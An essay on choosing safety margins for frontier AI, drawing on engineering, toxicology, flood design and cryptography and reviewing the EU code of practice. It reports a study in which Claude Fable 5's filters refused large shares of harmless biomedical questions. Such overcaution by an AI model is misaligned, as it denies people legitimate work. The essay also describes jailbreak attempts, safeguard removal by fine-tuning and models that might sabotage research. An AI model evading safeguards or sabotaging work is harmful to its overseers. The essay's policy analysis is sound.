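Engineers have long disagreed over whether the probability of failure should replace the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that it should, because strength and load both vary. Their quotient, the safety factor, therefore varies too, and a single value of it has engineering significance only as an average. The table above supports this, since the safe beam and the dangerous one both have a factor of 1.5.

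In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, the philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that the two methods serve different purposes. They think probabilities are especially useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain to calculate an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are indispensable for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

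Such dangers can account for most of the overall risk. Say an engineer calculates that a beam has a 0.02% chance of failing, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, such as leaving out a kind of load nobody considered. If the beam would fail half the time in that case, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 25 times the calculated figure. Measuring the known loads more precisely would hardly change that risk, but using a stronger beam might.

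Supporters of probabilistic design can reply that the 1% is itself a probability, so it belongs in the calculation. The TU Delft textbook *Probabilistic Design* lists errors in the engineer's model among the things probability theory can account for. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, agrees that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle cover every uncertainty. But he observes that engineers still add other protections, such as designing for robustness.

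The reply works best for mistakes that somebody has thought of. It is hard to say what probability a developer in early 2024 would have given to a gain as large as the one from reasoning training. But a safety factor covers only surprises smaller than the factor, and that gain was probably larger than Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe these rules as methods for making decisions from incomplete data rather than criteria of what is right. This also fairly describes the sixfold buffer, which was a usable rule for deciding when to test but could not show that a model within the buffer was safe.

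Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) argues that the ethics of safe design includes working out how far designers are responsible for later misuse of their products. Bridge builders seldom have to consider this, but misuse is a large part of the safety problem for a company that releases an AI model.

### Dividing by a hundred

Toxicologists face a problem much like that of AI testers. They can't poison people to find a dangerous dose, so they test animals and leave a margin. They traditionally take the highest dose at which the animals show no harmful effect and divide it by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for a person who weighs 70 kilograms.

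*Current practice and recommendations*, a review of how risk assessors allow for differences between people, traces the 100-fold safety factor to a 1954 proposal by Lehman and Fitzhugh. The usual justification is that people may be ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and some people ten times as sensitive as others, but the number came before that reasoning. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013), Lehman and Fitzhugh chose 100 arbitrarily, and it was originally supposed to cover the combined effects of several chemicals as well. Toxicologists later split each ten into smaller factors, chosen partly so that they would still multiply to 100 and nobody would have to reassess every known chemical.

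Martin and colleagues also collected evidence on how often each factor of ten is too small. One comparison of 61 cancer drugs divided the dose that kills a tenth of the animals by the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The ratio was above ten for 37% of the drugs in mice, 19% in rats, 5% in monkeys and 3% in dogs. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the patients were seriously ill and cancer drugs are not typical chemicals. The only study of overall variation between healthy adult individuals used rats. In 490 tests of lethal doses, a factor of ten would have been too small for 8% of the chemicals.

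Martin and colleagues conclude that the factor of 100 was meant to be adequate, not to cover the worst case. Others think it is more cautious than it looks. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* accepts that people's sensitivity can vary several hundredfold, but points out that toxicologists apply the human factor to a dose that already affects the more sensitive people, so the factor doesn't have to span the whole range. This defence is strongest when the starting dose comes from a varied group of people, and weaker when it comes from laboratory animals, which breeders keep genetically similar.

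The rule has lasted partly because regulators worldwide use it. In October 2026 the European Food Safety Authority kept it as the default and called for an international expert group to examine its basis. The authority's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) divides the factor of ten for species differences into 4 for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly the chemical then acts. Measurements can replace any of these factors. If data showed that people and rats differ by a factor of only 1.5 in how they absorb and break down a chemical, the total would fall to 1.5 × 2.5 × 10, or about 38, while a difference of 12 would raise it to 300.

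AI developers could copy this structure even though they lack the data behind it. For example, a buffer in effective compute might allow a factor of 4 for growth between tests, 3 for a year of new methods and 2 for what the testers missed. Multiplied together, these give 24, four times Anthropic's old buffer. The numbers are guesses, but critics could challenge each one separately, and a company with better evidence could replace one and keep the rest.

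Toxicologists estimate their tenfold safety factors by comparing species across dozens or hundreds of chemicals. The equivalent for AI would be a large set of models with records of both what the first tests showed and what later methods got the models to do. So far there are only scattered cases, such as the Naptime experiments. Developers could build this record by retesting their old models whenever a major new method appears.

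In toxicology, a study with few animals may miss a harmful effect and so report a higher "safe" dose than a larger study would. If 50 animals show no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. Martin and colleagues note that some doses with no observed effect actually correspond to effects as large as 25%. Dividing the reported dose by a fixed number doesn't correct for this, so a poor experiment can lead to a looser exposure limit. Similarly, a fixed margin above a model's test score gives less protection when poor elicitation has lowered the score.

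The European authority prefers a method that removes some of this reward. Toxicologists fit a curve to the data, find the dose that causes a small effect chosen in advance, and use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. A smaller study has a wider interval and so gives a lower permitted dose. AI developers can already do something similar by basing safeguards on the upper confidence bound for a model's success rate instead of the observed rate, though this corrects only for too few attempts, not for a bad scaffold.

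### The worst event on record

Builders of dams, sea walls and nuclear plants often choose a design level from the historical record, such as the height of the largest known flood, and add a margin to it.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan shows how a safety margin can be too small. Its original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave in 1960. In 2002 its operator, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 14 metres. It flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The 1960 wave had shown only that a tsunami could reach at least 3.1 metres. TEPCO's revision added a margin of 2.6 metres to that height, but the plant needed a margin of nearly 11 metres to allow for the 2011 tsunami.

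Simple arithmetic shows how little a short record proves. If the danger is the same every year and the years are independent, the largest event in n + m years is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that the next m years will break a record of n years is therefore

m / (n + m).

A plant that runs for 40 years has a 40% chance of being hit by a wave larger than any in the previous 60 years. With 400 years of records, the chance is still 9%. These probabilities don't measure how much larger the new wave would be.

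Better evidence existed at Fukushima. Geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami in 869, and in 2008 TEPCO calculated that an offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the plant. That estimate was based on what the fault might do rather than on what people had measured at the site. OpenAI followed the same principle when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, creating a bad case instead of waiting for one. A good estimate of the ceiling helps only if somebody acts on it, and TEPCO commissioned further study of its estimate but had not built new defences by 2011.

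The historical record is an even worse guide for AI. The formula assumes the danger stays constant, but METR's time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, developers should expect new models to break the record several times a year.

### The best attack anyone has published

Cryptographers set margins against intelligent opponents, which makes their field the closest to AI safety. They rarely have proof that a system is secure, so they make its keys long enough that the best known attack is impractical. A system has k bits of security if that attack takes about 2ᵏ operations, so each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work.

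Some ciphers have a safety margin that can be counted in rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the data. AES-128, a standard cipher, uses ten rounds, and published attacks that are much faster than guessing the key reach only seven. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) defines the security margin as the gap between those two numbers. He argues that AES and several similar designs have more rounds than they need, because designers seldom revise their first cautious choice when years of attacks make little progress.

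In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made the attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still didn't reach an eighth round, so the three spare rounds remained. The speedup weakens Aumasson's case a little, because slow progress by human experts no longer shows that progress will stay slow.

The model did far more damage to HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) says its designers' confidence in the parameters came from practical attempts to break the scheme. They had chosen key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

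HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in more than a thousand dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of this lattice could halve the number of security bits. They didn't have such a symmetry and concluded that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Claude Mythos Preview later found one, using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing and working with a researcher who was not an expert in lattices. One of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

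*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) reports how much computation the new attack needs. The table compares this with the designers' estimates. The third column gives an upper limit based on a proof, and the last column uses the kind of approximation the designers used.

| Version | Designers' estimate | New attack, upper limit | New attack, approximate cost |
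|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 150 bits | 108 bits | 81 bits |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 bits | 182 bits | 146.5 bits |

For HAWK-512 alone, the upper limit means the attack takes about four trillion times less computation. NIST, which runs the competition, requires HAWK-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it puts at about 143 bits. HAWK-512 had a margin of 7 bits above that requirement, but the reviewers had missed a way to reduce the attack's difficulty by at least 42 bits.

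Nobody can yet carry out an attack of 108 bits. But Straznickas and Weis recovered keys from HAWK-256, a smaller version the designers had published as a target, in a few hours on one server. The HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Hacker News (2026).

There were warnings about HAWK before the weakness was found. A participant in the discussion thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's view that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed a more complete understanding. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He also said the team had knowingly pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and "went one step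 too far". A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, so the weakness would probably have come to light soon without AI.

Two years without a successful attack were therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, and the near misses deserved more weight. The same applies to an AI model that keeps failing a dangerous task at the last step.

Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its security but remove the efficiency that made it attractive. Cryptographers still have an advantage over AI developers because an attacker's work grows exponentially with key length, whereas no known safeguard for AI models doubles an attacker's work for each small increase in the defender's effort. However, longer keys help only if the attack remains slow. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, was broken in an hour on a laptop, and no practical increase in key size would have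 made it secure.

Cryptographers also publish their designs and invite anyone to attack them before they are put to use. HAWK's failure did little harm because nobody had deployed it. AI companies usually give outsiders much less time and access to test their models before release, although they could change both.

### Few failures, adaptive attackers and rising capability

Engineers can check their margins against a long history of structures that stood or fell. By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate of at most 0.02% takes about 15,000 comparable structures with no failures. Far fewer frontier models exist, and they differ too much for one model's record to be strong evidence about another's. Developers can study smaller incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, but they have no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

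Unlike wind and water, attackers look for the weakest part of a structure. If ten safeguards have an average strength of 15 and a standard deviation of 1, a load that falls on one at random meets an average strength of 15, while an attacker who can find the weakest meets a strength of about 13.5. RAND's classes of attacker are partly an attempt to deal with this, since they describe what an opponent could do on purpose rather than how often something goes wrong by chance.

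The load on an AI safeguard also keeps growing. The first beam, with a strength of 15 tonnes and an average load of 10, had a 0.02% probability of failure. If the average load rises by one tonne a year, that probability reaches 8% after three years, and the safety factor falls from 1.5 to 1.15. An engineer who expected this would design for the load at the end of the beam's life. Cryptographers move to longer keys as computers get faster and attacks improve. An AI company can similarly strengthen its safeguards each year, unless it has released the model's weights.

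## What a wider margin costs and how its size can be chosen

A wide margin costs money, takes time and blocks useful work, but a narrow one raises the risk of a disaster. A simple model shows how a developer could weigh these against each other.

Suppose each unit of margin costs k, and a shortfall costs L. A shortfall occurs when the unseen gap G exceeds the margin M, so the expected total cost is

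kM + L × P(G > M).

Let f be the probability density of G, so that f(m) shows how likely gaps close to m are. Widening the margin by a tiny amount d costs kd and protects against gaps between M and M + d, which saves L × f(M) × d on average. Widening is worthwhile as long as L × f(M) is greater than k, so the developer should stop where

f(M) = k/L.

The chosen margin must lie on the falling part of f. Where f is rising, each added unit of margin prevents more shortfalls than the one before, so the developer should keep widening the margin.

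The best margin depends on the shape of f, as two distributions with an average gap of 1 show. The first is exponential, with density e^(−m), which makes large gaps extremely rare. The second has density 2/(1 + m)³, and its heavy tail makes large gaps uncommon but not extremely rare. The best margin is ln(L/k) for the exponential distribution and (2L/k)^(1/3) − 1 for the heavy-tailed one. The numbers in the table are only illustrations, with margins in multiples of the average gap.

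| L/k | Best margin, exponential | Remaining chance of a shortfall | Best margin, heavy tail | Remaining chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1% | 4.8 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 11.6 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 26.1 | 0.14% |

When a shortfall costs 100 times as much as a unit of margin, the shape of the distribution hardly affects how wide the margin should be. When it costs 10,000 times as much, a heavy-tailed distribution requires a margin almost three times as wide as a light-tailed one does.

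A developer can learn very little about the tail from tests. About 5% of gaps exceed 3 if the tail is exponential and 6% if it is heavy, so a developer that retested 20 old models would expect to find about one such gap either way. The distributions differ clearly only for very large gaps. One gap in 121 exceeds 10 if the tail is heavy, but only one in 22,000 if it is exponential, and 20 models would probably include no gap that large in either case.

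A developer that can't tell whether it faces an exponential or a heavy-tailed distribution should favour the wider margin when the stakes are high. At an L/k of 10,000, wrongly assuming an exponential distribution raises the expected cost from about 40k to 105k, while wrongly assuming a heavy tail raises it only from about 10k to 26k.

### What the safeguards cost

Computing has become one of the smaller costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers against weapons-related requests added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. It checks all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more.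 Such improvements justify a wider margin because they lower k. If k falls tenfold, a developer's L/k rises from 100 to 1,000, and its best margin in the heavy-tailed case rises from 4.8 to 11.6.

Those refusal rates come from filters that block a narrow range of content. The filters on Claude Fable 5 were much broader. They covered most biology questions, as well as chemistry and cybersecurity, and sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

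People in medicine and biology bore a heavier burden than that average suggests. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight benchmarks before Anthropic narrowed the filters, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
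| Biomedical research papers (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Images of diseased tissue (PathVQA) | 171 | 41.5% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

The three other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks. Difficulty explained little of the difference on the licensing exam, because all three correctly answered 83% of the questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. Among the rare diseases, Fable 5 refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the wording that described the model as a clinical support system, Fable 5 still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before.

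In this study, a refusal meant no answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the fallback to another model is optional for testers. With a fallback, the loss from a refusal is only the difference in performance between the two models. That difference is small on the licensing exam, where Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% overall and Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered. It may be larger for rare diseases. Opus 4.8's first guess was right in 27.4% of cases, while Fable 5's was right in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered after the rewording, though those cases may have been unusually easy.

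A filter can also block many harmless requests without giving much extra protection, so the share of requests a company blocks is a poor measure of its margin. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. In a worse case, reported in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a standard toxicity filter blocked 4.4% to 7.7% of legitimate biology requests on two models, yet did not distinguish more dangerous requests from less dangerous ones.

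Anthropic has reduced some of the disruption to harmless work. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters. Fable 5.1 could also look for flaws in source code, which defenders need to do. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the new model was better at cyber tasks, and that it would still block some harmless and borderline requests.

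Much professional work remains blocked on the public model. Security teams can't use it for penetration testing, in which they attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and biologists can't use it for drug development. Medical research sometimes looks dangerous because it involves harmful substances. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The lost benefits could be large. When Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. In September 2026, only vetted organisations in the United States could use that version.

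The other main drawback of a wider margin is delay. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, and the public got a model of that class two months later. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. It instead released the model with very broad filters, so the burden fell mostly on people with biology questions, who waited two months for the August improvement. That was a sensible trade if most users had little need for biology.

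### Precaution and proportionality

Under a precautionary approach, a developer acts against a grave danger before anyone has proved it exists. The model supports this when the stakes are high and nobody knows how heavy the tail is, because a margin that is too narrow is then a worse mistake than one that is too wide. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5, accepting many wrongly blocked requests because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

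Strict precaution sets no upper limit on the margin. As L grows without limit, so does the best margin, and under either distribution only withholding the model rules out a shortfall. But withholding it also does harm if it makes patients wait longer for a treatment.

Under the principle of proportionality, a company stops widening the margin when the next addition would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent. In the heavy-tailed case with an L/k of 10,000, widening the margin from 9 to 10 prevents expected harm worth about 17 times its cost. Widening it from 26 to 27 roughly breaks even, and widening it from 40 to 41 prevents harm worth less than a third of its cost. The principle also gives the company a reason to make its filters more precise, since that lowers the cost of the same protection.

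The drawbacks of a wider margin are easier to see than its benefits. Anthropic can count blocked requests, and frustrated customers complain about them, but nobody can count the attacks that never happened because a filter made the attacker give up. A company that weighs only what it can measure will therefore tend to choose too narrow a margin.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a more basic objection. They argue that capability tests are valuable but set no upper bound on capabilities, so nobody should rely on them as the main way to ensure that AI is safe. In the terms of this model, no amount of testing would let a developer estimate the tail of f well enough to solve f(M) = k/L. If they are right, a developer should put more effort into measures that help however large G is, such as limiting who can use an AI model and being able to shut it down.

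Their argument is strongest for irreversible decisions. A developer can still use tests to learn which abilities need protection first, and can replace a filter based on a mistaken test result within weeks.

### When a mistake can be undone

If a developer notices and corrects a fraction r of shortfalls before they cause serious harm, the expected loss from a shortfall falls from L to (1 − r)L. If L/k is 10,000 and the developer catches 90% of shortfalls in time, it can choose its margin as if L/k were 1,000. In the heavy-tailed case, the best margin then falls from 26.1 to 11.6, or to 4.8 if the developer catches 99%.

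Staged access, monitoring and retesting raise r. A developer can start with a small group of vetted users, watch what they do, test the model again as methods improve, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic used several of these measures with its Mythos-class models. It first gave access to selected cyber defenders, then released a restricted version to the public and planned separate access programmes for security and biology professionals. It also required itself to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests.

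Monitoring also has a drawback, because some businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. By September, Anthropic had developed a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Until that system was ready, the company let eligible customers use the models without data retention.

Monitoring also works only if the developer notices an attack in time. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before attackers use them at scale. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Some harm is irreversible even on a closely watched service, because a user who has obtained dangerous instructions still has them after the company bans the user.

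For an open-weight model, r is close to zero, because the developer can't recall it and users can remove its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that users sometimes remove safeguards by accident when they fine-tune the model on harmless examples.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards the safety gap. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the rate at which it complies with harmful requests. In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 30% of such questions correctly, a large one answers 80%, and each complies with 5% of harmful requests. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the small model's score rises from 1.5% to 28.5% and the large model's from 4% to 76%. The researchers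 found the same pattern in two families of open-weight models, where the safety gap widened as the models got larger, which means that refusal training hid more dangerous capability in the larger models.

The margin for an open-weight release also has to allow for years of new methods, which widen the gap. If they double the average gap, the best margin at an L/k of 10,000 rises from 9.2 to 17 in the exponential case and from 26.1 to 41 in the heavy-tailed case. In practice, a developer can get such a margin only by releasing models whose demonstrated abilities are far below the dangerous level. Users then lose access to more capable models that they could adapt freely and use while keeping their data private.

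### Competition and marginal risk

A careful company may doubt that its margin matters if its rivals have none. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In July 2026, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

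It therefore made some of its commitments depend on its competitors. The strictest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
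| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The table leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a close rival's safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic may still pause in that case, but has not promised to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If every developer adopted the second commitment, a single secretive company could prevent that commitment from taking effect anywhere.

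Competition also lowers a company's estimate of its risk if it uses marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the danger that a model adds to what other models already pose. If 90% of the harm from a shortfall would happen anyway because attackers would use a rival's model, the company's contribution is 10% of L. An L/k of 10,000 becomes 1,000, and the best margin in the heavy-tailed case falls from 26.1 to 11.6. If 99% of the harm would happen anyway, the best margin falls to 4.8.

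This makes some sense for misuse, since blocking a request achieves little if an equally capable model without filters will answer it. It makes much less sense for a model that acts on its own. A rival's badly behaved model doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to sabotage its research, so the two risks add up.

Even for misuse, this reasoning can lead every developer to lower its margin to that of the weakest. Suppose five companies each assume that attackers could turn to one of the others, and each chooses a margin of 4.8 instead of 26.1. If the gaps in their models are independent and heavy-tailed, the chance that at least one margin is too small rises from 0.7% to 14%. Each company would be right that it adds little to the danger from the other four, because they have lowered their margins too.

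Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real. But they think keeping a promise to pause while allowing exceptions for weaker competitors would have given Anthropic an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. Anthropic had already widened its exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version covered any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

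Anthropic has put some limits on arguing from marginal risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe the benefits of continuing and the company's efforts to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. These rules expose the reasoning to criticism, but they don't cap the risk Anthropic may accept.

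Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, then by Anthropic's own logic, it should push harder for regulation.

### Numeric risk tolerances

A fixed limit on risk would keep developers from lowering their margins to match the weakest competitor's. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing such limits from other industries. It cites a survey in which the maximum tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Levels that industries and governments regard as broadly acceptable are generally a hundred times lower.

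The proposal would use these figures to decide when a model needs a higher safety level, without counting the effect of its safeguards. A company would set its ASL-4 threshold within the maximum range and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues call this suggestion very tentative and want a government or industry body to develop the final standard.

They also object to measuring AI risk against existing risk. At the time, Anthropic's provisional ASL-4 threshold for misuse was the point at which AI created about as much risk in a field as all other sources combined. Some researchers estimated the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around one in 100 a year, a hundred times the loosest limit in the survey. Such estimates also vary, so a company could pick a convenient one. An absolute limit on the risk that AI adds would avoid both problems.

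A developer could also use its risk tolerance to set the width of the margin without estimating k or L. Suppose that one shortfall in a hundred leads to a catastrophe within a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in 10,000, the developer must keep the chance of a shortfall below 1%. The next table gives the margins this requires, again in multiples of the average gap.

| Tolerable risk per year | Margin, exponential | Margin, heavy tail |
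|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.2 | 99 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 18.4 | 9,999 |

If the tail is heavy, no realistic margin meets the strictest limit. The developer would have to either make shortfalls much less likely to end in catastrophe, for example by restricting access, or not release the model. With a precise tolerance, the developer therefore has to state what it assumes about the tail, even though the tail remains uncertain.

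The tolerance also depends on who chooses it. A developer pays much of the cost of its margin, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the developer counts only 1% of that harm, it will act as if L/k were 100 when the true figure is 10,000, and choose a margin of 4.8 when society would want 26.1.

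## Safety margins in law and regulation

Governments have a reason to step in because a developer bears only part of the harm from a narrow safety margin. The European Union has gone furthest, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI that explicitly requires a margin but doesn't specify how wide it should be.

The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to give companies a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the chapter on safety and security, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

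Signing is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in other ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that a signatory that follows the code has a presumption of conformity with the Act. But the chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory with a poor margin could therefore still be breaking the law. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the code also affects companies that didn't sign, because the Commission draws on it when it assesses their alternatives.

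The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### From risk tiers to a decision

Measure 4.1 of the code sets out how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company first defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the company still has a limit to stay below. A company may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

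The company then explains how it will use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. When it applies them to a model, it has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allows for three sources of uncertainty: the model's abilities may change after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong (for example, because of under-elicitation), and safeguards may work less well than expected, for instance because attackers get around them.

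The first two sources correspond to L(t), the gains from later methods, and E, the elicitation gap on the day of the test. The third is different because it concerns the protection and not the model. If W is the amount by which the safeguards are weaker than the company believed, protection falls short when

E + L(t) + W > M.

A margin that only just covers hidden capability is therefore too narrow under the code, because it leaves nothing for a faulty filter.

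Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it has to take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

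Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Better testing methods, new tools and larger computing budgets can also require an update.

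For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, which almost gives the margin an expiry date. Exceptions include models whose capabilities haven't changed. A company might claim this exception for a model it hasn't modified, even though outsiders have found better ways to use it. The separate duty to respond to better testing methods should cover many such cases, but only if the company notices them.

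### Naming the attackers

Measure 6.1 applies similar reasoning to security. A company must set a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. It must allow for both the abilities the company's models have now and those it expects them to have, which suits defences that take years to build.

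The code sets no minimum level of security here. A company must include state hackers in its security goal only if it expects them, and the company decides whether it does. Measure 6.1 also doesn't specify which insiders count, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is enough, since it covers ordinary employees but not those with the access to steal a model. The company must still explain in its Model Report how far its security matches relevant standards or guidance, and the code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example.

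A model that is less capable than some open-weight model is exempt from the security requirements. A thief would gain little from stealing it.

### How much the word "appropriate" decides

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets in detail a different part of the code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and ends with a checklist for companies. No similar guide to the safety margin appears to exist, but applying the same three methods shows how much the code leaves open.

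The ordinary meaning of "appropriate" sets only loose limits. The code's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. That rules out a margin too narrow to absorb errors the company already knows about, or one far wider than any plausible error. The definition also allows companies to rely on best practice, which the glossary describes as whatever providers of such models accept as best. If they all accept vague margins, the term gives a regulator little basis for objecting.

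To follow Measure 4.1, a company must consider all three sources of uncertainty, however wide its margin. Measure 7.2 also requires details, so it is not enough to write "we applied an appropriate margin".

The code's introductory recitals support both larger and smaller safety margins. One endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, as is the case for most dangerous capabilities. But the only specific step it bases on that principle is that companies should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. Another recital calls for measures in proportion to the risk.

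The code's safety margin is meant to keep risk acceptable, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself, so the margin's purpose doesn't determine how large it should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established standards, which usually start from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. The code also sets no numeric limit on risk from which a company could calculate its margin.

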